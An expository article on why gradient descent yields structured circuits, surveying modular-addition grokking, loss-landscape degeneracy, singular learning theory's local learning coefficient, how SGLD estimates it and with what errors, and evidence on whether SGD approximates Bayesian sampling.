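# Why gradient descent produces structured circuits, and whether the geometry of the loss can predict them

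## The question: why training produces the circuits it does

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers choose the general form of the function, collect example inputs with the desired outputs, and run an algorithm that changes the parameters little by little to reduce the errors on the examples. When researchers examine the trained network, they often find orderly internal mechanisms that nobody designed. Why training produces such mechanisms, and why one kind rather than another, is an open problem in deep learning.

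Modular addition is the standard small example. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to add two numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 positions, where the count returns to zero after 112, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and all the training procedure did was lower the error on those pairs and keep the weights small. The finished network converted each number into sines and cosines at five frequencies and added the numbers by combining rotations around a circle. Nobody had put sines into the data or the design. A memorised table of answers would also have fit the training pairs perfectly, and for roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data the network did memorise, without using those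 frequencies. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite this case as one that researchers understood only in retrospect.

### Loss, landscape, feature and circuit

Four ingredients define a training run, in the scheme of Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*: the architecture (the form of the function), the data, the task and the learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a single number L(θ) that measures how badly the network with parameters θ does on the data. The usual learning rule is gradient descent. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient ∇L, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and moves all the parameters a short way downhill:

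θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

The learning rate, η, sets the length of the step. Practical optimisers add refinements such as momentum and weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Researchers can record every quantity in this process, so Simon and colleagues see its complexity as the obstacle to a theory.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines the loss landscape as the graph of the average training error as a function of the weights. With two parameters, the graph is a surface that one can draw as hills and valleys above a plane. The modular addition network has more than 200,000 parameters, and its landscape has a horizontal direction for each one.

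A feature is a property of the input that the trained network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes. One example is the cosine of an input number at one frequency. A circuit is a set of network components that researchers have shown, by intervening on them, to carry out an identifiable computation together.

The last condition matters because patterns in weights can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. A common test is ablation, in which the researcher removes or replaces a component's output and measures how the predictions change. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except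 the five lowered it by 70%. They then ablated the neurons that feed the output layer. Keeping only the ten directions that the output layer reads from them (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) halved the loss. Removing only those ten directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. The network therefore depends on these components and needs little else for this task. Few circuits in larger networks have passed such tests this clearly, and the field still has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description, as Simon and colleagues point out.

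### Degeneracy: a minimum shaped like a valley

It is natural to picture a trained network as a ball at the bottom of a bowl, with one best setting of the parameters and higher loss in every direction. Two weights are enough to show why this picture fails. Take a network that multiplies its input x first by w and then by v, so that its output is vwx, and suppose the data ask for an output equal to the input. Up to a constant, the loss is

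L(v, w) = ½(vw − 1)²

Only the product of the weights matters. The settings (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1) all give the same function and a loss of zero, as does every other point on the curve vw = 1. *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (2026) opens with this example and compares the curve to a thalweg, the line that joins the lowest points of a valley floor.

At any point on the curve, the curvature of the loss, given by its second derivatives, is zero along the valley floor and v² + w² across it. The walls therefore have a curvature of 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). The gradient also vanishes at the origin, but the origin is a saddle point, because the loss falls if both weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs.

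Degeneracy means that some parameter changes leave the loss unchanged or almost unchanged. Larger networks have a lot of it. Many architectures let some weights change continuously while others compensate, as in the example above, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains how each such symmetry turns an isolated minimum into a connected set of points with equal loss. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) cites earlier experiments that also found degeneracy in trained networks. Across various models and tasks, most of the curvatures of the loss were zero or close to it at the end of training.

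In the two-weight network, the degeneracy doesn't affect the function, since every point on the floor computes the same one. In general, though, networks with equal loss can compute different functions. Hoogland (2025), in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, distinguishes two ways training data can fail to determine a network. Two networks can reach the same loss by different means, and even two networks that behave identically on all the training data can diverge on new inputs. In modular addition, for example, a memorised table and a rotation around a circle both score perfectly on the training pairs, but only the rotation gives correct sums for pairs the network never saw.

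### What a theory would have to say

Given a dataset, an architecture and an optimiser, which internal structure will form during training, when will it form, and why does it form instead of others that fit the data equally well?

The question includes the architecture and the optimiser because the data alone do not determine which circuit a network learns. According to the survey of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), simple feed-forward networks with one hidden layer spread modular addition over every available frequency, which would be 56 for arithmetic modulo 113, whereas one-layer transformers used between three and eight. Changing the training settings could also produce a qualitatively different mechanism. Neuroscientists who use artificial networks as models of the brain face the same problem. *How much neuroscience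 does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) reports that different networks learn different ways to memorise arbitrary sequences. Plain recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, store the items in separate slots, while recurrent networks with an external memory learn a mechanism that resembles tracking position in space. The paper calls for a theory that connects a task to the algorithm a network learns, in addition to interpreting networks after training.

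### Three kinds of answer

One answer starts from the geometry of the solutions. If many more parameter settings implement one mechanism than another, a learner that weighs settings by how well they fit should end up with the first mechanism more often. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT) formalises this idea. It applies to models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour, and it measures each solution's degeneracy with a quantity called the local learning coefficient. The theory describes the posterior, the probability distribution over parameters that Bayesian inference gives for the available data. Hoogland illustrates it with two basins, a narrow one with slightly lower loss and a broad one with slightly higher loss. With few data points, the posterior concentrates on the broad basin; past a critical amount of data, it switches to the narrow one. A simpler,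 less accurate solution can therefore be favoured at first. This possibility is central to the account of how data shape a model in *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on AI alignment. Nobody trains large networks by Bayesian inference, however. Hoogland treats the Bayesian picture as an idealisation of gradient descent, and its predictions as hypotheses to test on ordinary networks.

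Other researchers look for an explanation in the path that gradient descent takes from its starting point. In the two-weight network, if the steps are very small, v² − w² keeps its initial value throughout training. A run that starts at (2, 0) therefore finishes near (2.06, 0.49), and one that starts at (1, 0) finishes near (1.27, 0.79). Both end on the same valley floor with the same loss, so only the starting point explains the difference. The path also affects internal structure. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a student network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a teacher network with three. When the experimenters multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights barely moved and no clusters formed. The data and the number of neurons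 were therefore not enough to predict which outcome would occur.

The remaining candidate is the structure of the data. In the two-weight example, changing the target from x to 3x moves the valley to vw = 3, whatever the optimiser does. Hoogland argues that data matter more than the other ingredients of training, because one architecture trained on two datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same dataset often learn very similar representations. Simon and colleagues collect considerable evidence for such convergence across random starts, architectures and even between vision and language models, but they add that how much convergence appears depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Results on modular addition suggest that the data determine only part of what a network learns. Feed-forward networks and transformers both learn sines and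 cosines for this task, probably because of the data, but they differ in how many they use and how they combine them, which the data cannot explain.

These answers are compatible. The data and the architecture determine the loss landscape, and training follows a path across it. Researchers disagree about which of the three they need to calculate to predict the outcome.

### Who is working on it

Timaeus, the research organisation that has mainly pursued the geometric answer, set out to use SLT to trace how patterns in the training data shape a model's behaviour through the loss landscape. Its research programme, developmental interpretability, studies the structure of networks as it forms and treats training as a series of transitions between kinds of solution. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that in June 2026 researchers from Timaeus joined members of the alignment team at the UK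 AI Security Institute, a government body, to found a nonprofit. They first named it Sequent and now call it Resolution. The founders write in their announcement that SLT might show when to intervene in training to influence a model, but not what behaviour to aim for.

Simon and colleagues propose a "learning mechanics", modelled on mechanics in physics. They see its beginnings in networks simple enough to solve exactly, the limit of infinitely large networks, empirical laws such as the smooth fall of loss with scale, theories of training settings, and behaviour that recurs across very different systems. They say the developmental interpretability community is pursuing the same goal with a different toolkit, and they expect the two to be able to share tools. They also say interpretability researchers have mostly described which mechanisms networks learn, and have left open how and why those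 mechanisms form.

Two features of their programme limit how much it can explain about circuits. It aims mainly to describe coarse averages over many weights and examples, and its proponents concede that such a theory is too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. They also expect a mechanics of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. Most of the networks whose circuits researchers know in detail are of this kind, so the best test cases may fall outside the theory's scope. Simon and his colleagues allow for the opposite view, that any complete theory must also cover the simplified settings.

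Popular accounts sometimes credit the geometric approach with more than it has shown. A personal post of March 2026, *Singular Learning Theory and the Geometry of Neural Network Interpretability*, explains well that researchers can observe, name and ablate circuits but lack a theory of why they emerge. It also acknowledges that SLT cannot yet predict which features will appear. Its mathematics is less reliable. The post says the posterior moves towards more degenerate solutions as data accumulate, but in Hoogland's account it moves from the simpler solution to the more accurate one. The post also treats this change in the posterior as a change over training steps. Finally, it claims that Schur's lemma, a theorem about symmetry, forces networks to use sines and cosines for modular addition. The lemma constrains only linear maps that already respect the symmetry of the task. A network with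 random initial weights does not respect that symmetry, and the one that Nanda and colleagues studied fitted all its training pairs before it used sines and cosines.

### Four grades of success

"Explaining circuits" can mean several things of very different difficulty, and it helps to fix a scale before looking at particular cases.

In the weakest kind of answer, researchers already know the circuit and use the theory to explain why training would favour it. This is useful, but a flexible theory can explain almost any outcome.

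Tracking further requires a quantity that, measured at intervals during training, changes as the structure forms. Nanda and colleagues found such quantities for modular addition. One was the loss after removing every frequency except the final five, which began to improve well before the network's accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. But they could compute it only after finishing training and analyzing the network to identify those five frequencies. A measure that doesn't require knowing the final circuit would be a stronger form of tracking.

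A theory is predictive if someone can use it to work out from the data, the architecture and the optimiser what will form, and commit to the answer before looking inside the trained network. Predictions can be partial. Someone might predict that sines and cosines will appear but not which frequencies, or predict the structure but not when it will form. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general way to calculate in advance when the transition would happen.

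Controlling means choosing the data or training settings so that a specified structure forms or fails to form. Hoogland ultimately wants this from the theory, because developers shape a model's capabilities and values largely through its training data. Experimenters can sometimes control what forms without a prediction, by trial and error. In the modular addition experiments, they learned by training the networks that those without weight decay or some other form of regularisation never made the jump to correct answers on unseen pairs. Such a result supports a theory only if the theory identified what to change, and in which direction, before the experiment.

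## Singular learning theory: how the shape of the loss ranks solutions

Singular learning theory uses an exponent to measure how many parameter settings near a solution fit the data almost as well. Classical statisticians rarely needed to measure this, because the number of parameters determined the exponent in the models they studied.

### Regular and singular models

The theory treats a network as a statistical model, which assigns a probability p(y | x, θ) to each output y, given an input x and parameters θ. The loss L(θ) is the average of −log p(y | x, θ) over the data. The cross-entropy loss of language models has this form, and so does squared error if the outputs have Gaussian noise.

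The Fisher information matrix, I(θ), describes how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters. Its entry for two parameters is the average product of the derivatives of log p with respect to each. If a small nonzero change δ satisfies δᵀI(θ)δ = 0, the predictions stay the same to first order. No such change exists where I(θ) is positive definite. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) calls a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and I(θ) is positive definite everywhere, and singular otherwise.

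The two-weight network from the previous section, with output vwx, fails both conditions. If the inputs have an average square of 1 and the noise has variance 1, the network's Fisher matrix has rows (w², vw) and (vw, v²). Its determinant is w²v² − (vw)², which is zero for all values of v and w. A small step in the direction (v, −w) leaves the predictions unchanged to first order. On the valley floor, this direction points along the floor.

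In a regular model with d parameters, the loss around the best setting is a quadratic bowl, and with enough data the posterior inside it becomes approximately Gaussian. How fast the bowl's volume shrinks depends only on d. In a singular model, the bottom can be a valley, a crossing of valleys or something flatter than any quadratic, and its shape can differ between two equally good solutions in the same network.

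### Measuring the room around a solution

Take a local minimum θ* and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds L(θ*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, Watanabe's theory gives

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the positive integer m is its multiplicity. Watanabe first defined λ for a whole model, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single solution. When m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution each time the permitted error halves. A lower λ means more room.

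With one weight and loss w², the loss is below ε when w lies within √ε of zero, so the volume is proportional to ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, w only has to lie within ε^(1/4) of zero, so λ = 1/4.

For two weights u and v with loss (u + v)², the settings with loss below ε form a strip around the line u = −v. The strip's width is proportional to √ε and its length doesn't depend on ε, so λ = 1/2. A regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1.

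The loss u²v² is zero on both axes, and the good settings form a cross with arms that narrow away from the centre. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the cross covers a fraction √ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε) of the area. The exponent of ε is again λ = 1/2, but the logarithm makes m = 2.

| Loss near the minimum | λ | m | Share of the box with loss below 10⁻⁴ | Share with loss below 10⁻⁸ |
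|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| u²v² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| u² + v² (regular) | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |

Every point on the valley floor of the two-weight network has λ = 1/2 and m = 1, even though the walls are much steeper in some places than in others. Curvature changes the constant c but not the exponent. More generally, Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Older curvature-based measures of flatness lack this property. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) cites work showing that rewriting the same network in other coordinates can change them arbitrarily.

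The data also affect the geometry. If the target output is zero instead of x, the two-weight network's loss becomes ½v²w². The single curve becomes two crossing lines, and m rises to 2 where they cross.

### The free energy formula

The posterior weight of a region of parameter space is the integral

Z = ∫ exp(−nLₙ(θ)) φ(θ) dθ

over that region, where n is the number of training examples, Lₙ is the average loss on them, and φ is the prior, the distribution over parameters before any data arrive. The free energy is F = −log Z. The region with the lowest free energy therefore holds the most posterior probability.

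A rough calculation shows how λ comes in. Raising the loss by 1/n above the minimum divides the integrand by e, so most of the weight comes from settings within about 1/n of the minimum. Their volume is V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), and each contributes roughly exp(−nLₙ(θ*)). Minus the logarithm of the product is Watanabe's formula:

F = nLₙ(θ*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

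The first term penalises poor fit and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The second penalises solutions with little low-loss volume around them and grows much more slowly. The third lowers the free energy slightly as the multiplicity m increases; at n = 10,000, going from m = 1 to m = 2 lowers it by about 2.2. The prior and the curvature of the walls affect only the last term, which stays bounded as n grows. In a regular model λ = d/2, and the second term becomes the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models.

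The proof needs assumptions that real networks may not meet. The loss must be an analytic function of the parameters, and the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, which successive words in a text are not. The proof also assumes relatively finite variance, which requires, among other things, that all the best parameters give the same predictions. This condition holds if some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, as when one network generates the training labels for another. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

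One can also read the formula as a code length. The term nLₙ(θ*) is the length needed to encode the data once the parameters are known, and λ log n is the length needed to specify the parameters precisely enough. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect this reading to the Solomonoff distribution, an idealised measure that gives high probability to data that many short computer programs can generate. They construct one fixed program that draws parameters from the prior, to ever finer precision, and generates data from them. The data's code length under the Solomonoff distribution is then at most F plus a constant that covers the description of the model. It may be shorter, since programs outside the model might compress the data better.

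A low λ does not mean that a solution is simple in any absolute sense. Lau and colleagues, partly in reply to a critique by Skalse, construct a model with one weight between 0 and 1 and the output

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a simple function such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the data come from f₁, the loss near w = 1 grows like (1 − w)², and λ = 1/2. If they come from f₂, the loss near w = 0 grows like w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16. A much wider range of w gives nearly minimal loss for the lookup table because of the way the model uses its weight. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and suspect that in neural networks λ may track a more general kind of simplicity, but they leave this question to future work. An architecture can therefore give a complicated circuit a low λ, so λ has to be calculated for the actual network.

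### A competition between two solutions

Suppose a network has two solutions. Solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B, and its λ is lower by 10. If m and the bounded terms are equal, the difference in free energy is

F(A) − F(B) = 0.01n − 10 log n

At n = 1,000 the difference is about −59, so A has e⁵⁹ times as much posterior weight as B even though A fits worse. The difference reaches zero at n ≈ 9,100. At n = 10,000 it is about +8, and B has roughly 2,700 times as much weight as A. This switch is a phase transition in the posterior, and it is abrupt relative to the size of the dataset. The odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of A to 100 to 1 in favour of B within about 1,000 examples.

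The crossing point depends strongly on the loss gap. If A's loss were only 0.001 higher, A would keep its advantage until n ≈ 117,000. The omitted terms have a smaller effect. At the original gap, a multiplicity of 2 for A would delay the crossing by about 250 examples, and each unit of difference in the bounded terms would move it by about 110. If the two solutions were more closely matched, these terms could determine which one is favored.

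When two circuits have equal loss, the first term cancels, and the theory's basic prediction is that the one with the lower λ has more posterior weight for large n. The ratio of their weights grows like n raised to the difference in λ, so with 10,000 examples, a difference of 1 makes the ratio about 10,000.

In these formulas, n is the number of training examples, not the number of training steps. The modular addition network had about 3,830 training pairs throughout, so n stayed fixed while the network went from a memorised table to rotations. A ranking of solutions at fixed n can't predict the order in which training reaches them without a further argument about gradient descent. Lau and colleagues say that the role of λ in which solutions a learner prefers is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it extends to gradient descent.

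### Estimating λ from a trained network

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The method of Lau and colleagues samples settings around the trained network and measures how much the loss rises. It starts from the trained parameters θ* and defines a localised, tempered posterior,

p(θ) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²)

The factor β = 1/log n reduces the weight of the data, so samples spread out more than they would under the ordinary posterior. The term with γ pulls them back towards θ* like a spring.

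Next, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws samples from this distribution. Each step changes the parameters by

Δθ = (s/2)[−nβ∇L_batch(θ) + γ(θ* − θ)] + noise

where s is the step size, L_batch is the loss on a small random batch of data, and the noise is Gaussian with variance s in every direction. A step costs about as much as an ordinary training step. After an initial stretch, which the experimenter usually discards, the average loss over the remaining samples gives the estimate:

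λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at θ*)

The one-weight examples show why this works. Let t stand for nβ, and suppose there is no spring. If the loss is w², the samples follow a Gaussian with variance 1/(2t), which is also the average loss, and multiplying by t gives 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4t), which gives 1/4. In general, when the minimum loss is zero and m = 1, the integral of exp(−tL) shrinks like t^(−λ). The average loss is minus the derivative of the integral's logarithm with respect to t, so it is roughly λ/t. With 10,000 examples, t is about 1,086, so for a solution with λ = 100, the loss should rise by about 0.09 on average.

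Multiplicity adds a logarithm to the integral for u²v², which pushes the estimate below 1/2 by an amount that shrinks only like 1/log t. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) reports that this correction still shifts the practical target at t = 10,000.

The experimenter also has to choose γ. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the sampled region should be large enough to capture the volume of the minimum but small enough to leave out its neighbours. Lau and colleagues conjecture that their procedure recovers the true λ under suitable conditions on γ, but have not established what those conditions are. In a large network, the choice of γ matters because it affects how far the samples can spread, and therefore which alternative solutions enter the average.

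Estimating λ during training raises a different difficulty, because a half-trained network is usually not at a minimum. Cai works out the case of a loss with constant gradient g. The samples drift down the slope, so their average loss is lower than the loss at θ*, and the estimate is −t²‖g‖²/γ. A volume exponent cannot be negative, so this estimate reflects the slope and the spring rather than a volume exponent.

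Cai uses an alternative, the variance of the loss across samples multiplied by t², which needs no reference loss at θ*. On the even slope it gives +t²‖g‖²/γ, which still isn't an LLC. The variance also includes noise from evaluating the loss on small batches, which made up an estimated 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40 in Cai's experiments with small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure, which estimates the local volume rather than the exponent. It needs few samples, whereas SGLD may need many passes through the data to settle, and it also works far from a minimum.

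### How accurate the estimates are

Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them. The exact learning coefficients of these networks are known, and the estimates matched them closely in networks of up to 100 million parameters, including when ordinary gradient descent had found the minimum.

ResNet18, an image classifier, had no exact value to compare with, so Lau and colleagues looked at how the estimate changed with the training settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with lower estimates and better accuracy on new images, even where most runs had reached zero training loss. They recommend comparing estimates between similar models and putting less weight on the absolute numbers.

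A newer test gives reason for caution. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, found an algorithm that computes λ exactly for models with two parameters, provided that a polynomial can stand in for the loss. They applied it to small networks that repeat the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer and raise each value to the power r between layers. They then ran the SGLD estimator on the same networks. With r = 2 they obtained:

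| Depth | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% too low |
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% too low |
| 3 | 3/28 ≈ 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% too low |
| 4 | 1/20 = 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% too low |
| 5 | 3/124 ≈ 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% too low |

The errors probably arise because the sampler starts at the minimum and has to move away from it before the loss rises. At depth 5 the loss begins with terms of degree 62 in the two parameters, so it is extremely flat near the minimum, and 10,000 steps may not take the samples far enough. Sergeant-Perthuis and his co-authors used the same step size, γ and number of steps throughout, and they note that the method is known to be sensitive to such choices, so better tuning might have reduced the errors. In a large network, though, nobody knows the exact answer to tune against, and no theory guarantees that the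 sampler has converged.

Comparing relative values does not fully avoid the problem. The estimates in the table fall with depth, as they should, but by a factor of more than 100, while the exact values fall by a factor of 31. At depth 2, the estimates even rank two networks in the wrong order. The exact λ is 0.188 for r = 3 and 0.150 for r = 4, while SGLD gave 0.081 and 0.093. Comparisons are safest between solutions with similar kinds of degeneracy, but that similarity is hard to check for two different circuits.

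### What mathematicians can calculate exactly

Researchers have derived exact learning coefficients for mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines, some Bayesian networks, deep linear networks and certain networks with one hidden layer, including cases with the ReLU activation function. Each required its own analysis. The general method, resolution of singularities, changes coordinates until the loss near the solution becomes a product of powers of the new coordinates, then reads off λ from the exponents. Such coordinates always exist for analytic functions, but finding them is usually impractical.

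*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives upper bounds on λ for networks with one hidden layer and a wide class of smooth activation functions. For example, a network with one input, one output, three hidden units and no biases has six weights, and a regular model with six parameters would have λ = 3. If the true output is always zero, the upper bound on λ at the point where all six weights are zero is 5/6 for tanh and 1 for swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. The difference comes from which derivatives of the activation function are nonzero at the origin. The bound matches the known exact values for networks with one input, but it can be too high for networks with more.

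λ can also be bounded from below. Muta and Imaizumi prove that at any local minimum, λ is at least half the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This rank is the number of directions with nonzero curvature. The loss (u + v)² has one such direction, so the bound is 1/2, which equals λ. For w⁴ the bound is zero but λ = 1/4, because the second derivative is zero at the minimum even though the loss rises on both sides.

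Some results cover parts of larger architectures. A transformer's query and key matrices determine which positions an attention head reads from, and only their product affects the attention scores. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) analyses these matrices in a graph transformer while holding the other weights fixed. If both matrices are d × k and have full rank, they have 2dk entries, but k² independent directions change the matrices without changing their product. The coefficient is λ = (2dk − k²)/2. For d = 128 and k = 32 it is 3,584, compared with 4,096 for a regular model with as many parameters. The result assumes that a teacher network of the same form generated the data and that the inputs are varied enough to reveal every change in the product, which would need checking for each dataset.

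Varadarajan and colleagues also point out that only continuous symmetries lower λ. Swapping two hidden neurons produces a separate copy of the solution. Such copies multiply the total volume by a constant but create no flat direction, so they leave the exponent λ unchanged.

None of these methods gives λ for a complete, realistic transformer. The algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and his co-authors handles two parameters at a time. They suggest freezing all but two weights of a large model and calibrating the sampler against the exact result for those two, but they have not yet done it. For most networks whose circuits interest researchers, there is still no independent way to check estimates of λ.

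### Does the geometry record how a solution works?

So far λ has served as a measure of complexity. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) propose that the local geometry of the loss also reflects a solution's internal structure, so the posterior can distinguish two algorithms that compute the same function. They call this view structural Bayesianism.

Murfet and Troiani develop this idea for Turing machines, simple abstract computers that follow a finite table of rules. A universal machine can imitate any Turing machine by reading its rules from a description tape. Murfet and Troiani let the universal machine misread each entry of the tape with some probability. These probabilities are continuous parameters, and an ordinary error-free machine is a single point in a smooth space. Given a set of inputs with correct yes-or-no answers, they define a loss on this space. All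 the machines that answer every input correctly share the lowest loss, but the shape of the loss around each one can differ.

Its shape depends on which misreadings spoil the answer. For tape entry i and input x, let gᵢ(x) be the number of single misreadings of that entry that change the output. Murfet and Troiani work with a polynomial H, the average squared probability of a wrong answer, which has the same λ as the loss. At a correct machine its second derivatives satisfy

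½ ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = average over x of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)

where wᵢ is the coordinate for errors in entry i. If two entries affect the output in proportional ways on every input, some combination of their coordinates has no curvature. If the machine uses one group of rules for some inputs and a separate group for the rest, gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) is zero whenever i and j belong to different groups, and the matrix splits into blocks. In this setting, part of the program's control flow is visible in the curvature.

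Higher derivatives show other kinds of structure. Suppose a machine has d coordinates and still gives the right answer after any single misreading. The lowest-order terms in its probability of a wrong answer are then products of two error probabilities, so H starts at fourth order. This makes λ at most d/4, half the value for a machine where every entry matters independently. With enough data, the posterior favours the error-correcting machine, although a programmer might consider it the more complicated of the two.

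The evidence consists mostly of worked examples. Murfet and Troiani acknowledge that they have no general formal definition of a program's internal structure to compare the geometry with. They also expect the smaller terms of the free energy to matter in such problems, and describe λ as a starting point for the theory. They see the work as providing some theoretical grounding for inferring structure in neural networks, where the corresponding claim is still a hypothesis.

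Even if the hypothesis holds for networks, λ alone cannot identify a circuit. The losses w², (u + v)² and u²v² all have λ = 1/2, but their minima form a point, a line and two crossing lines, respectively. The information that Murfet and Troiani relate to structure lies in the full set of derivatives at a solution, which λ compresses into one number. That number also covers the whole network. When the loss is a sum of parts that share no parameters, their coefficients add up, so a rise of 5 in the total could come from any of them. To connect geometry to a particular circuit, researchers have to take many measurements, such as estimating λ for one attention head while freezing the other weights, or recording how each component responds to a slight shift in the data distribution.

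## Whether gradient descent follows that ranking

The free energy formula ranks regions of parameter space by how much posterior probability they hold. A training run starts from one random setting, follows one path and stops at a single point rather than producing a distribution, and the formula includes neither the start nor the path. The ranking applies to real networks only if gradient descent, repeated from many random starts, would end in each region about as often as the region's posterior probability predicts.

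### Noisy training as sampling

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so every step contains some random error. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares this process with Langevin dynamics, the noisy descent behind the SGLD sampler. The two would match if the errors were equally large in every direction and everywhere in parameter space. At the right noise level, SGD would then reach each minimum with a probability proportional to its evidence, the integral Z from the previous section.

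Real gradient noise is less uniform, but some of the mismatch can be corrected. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) studies SGD with a constant learning rate η, which eventually stops descending and fluctuates around a minimum. If a single weight θ has loss ½aθ² and its gradient varies between examples with variance c, SGD with batches of size B settles into a Gaussian distribution over θ with variance ηc/(2Ba). The posterior given n training examples has variance 1/(na), so setting η = 2B/(nc) makes the two variances equal.

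With more weights, one learning rate usually can't match the posterior variance in every direction. Suppose two weights have independent noise with variances 1 and 9. The formula of Mandt and his co-authors gives η = 0.4B/n as the best compromise. The first weight then has 0.2 times its posterior variance, and the second has 1.8 times its posterior variance. Rescaling the steps by the inverse of the noise covariance would give the exact posterior, but Mandt and his co-authors consider this impractical for large models.

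Their analysis assumes that the loss near the minimum is a quadratic bowl with positive curvature in every direction, and that noise acts in every direction. Degenerate minima break the first assumption and can break the second. In the two-weight network with output vwx, each example pushes the weights in the direction (w, v), which is across the valley and never along its floor. A step of size a changes v to v − aw and w to w − av, which multiplies v² − w² by 1 − a². If the training labels contain random errors, the steps never shrink to zero, and SGD drifts slowly towards v = w, where the valley walls are least steep. The posterior, however, stays spread along the floor as far as the prior allows. Every point on the floor has the same exponent, λ = 1/2, so the exponent cannot explain where SGD goes.

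The analysis also covers only the neighbourhood of one minimum. Mandt and colleagues write that it is hard to generalise about SGD's earlier search phase. If different circuits occupy different minima, SGD probably selects between them in that phase.

### Comparing the functions that training finds

Another approach is to ignore the path training takes and count how often it ends at each solution. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They used 10,000 training images and repeated the training a million times from random starts, stopping each run when the network first classified every training image correctly. They then recorded how each network labelled 100 new images and treated each distinct set of 100 labels as one function. About 10³⁰ such functions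 fit the training data.

To estimate the Bayesian probabilities, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates the posterior of a very wide network. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The two probabilities of a given function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error on the new images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

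Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other datasets, architectures and optimisers, including Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They conclude that SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler to first order, with smaller differences that depend on the training settings. They also cite work that found larger differences when researchers sampled the posterior of finite networks directly instead of using the Gaussian process.

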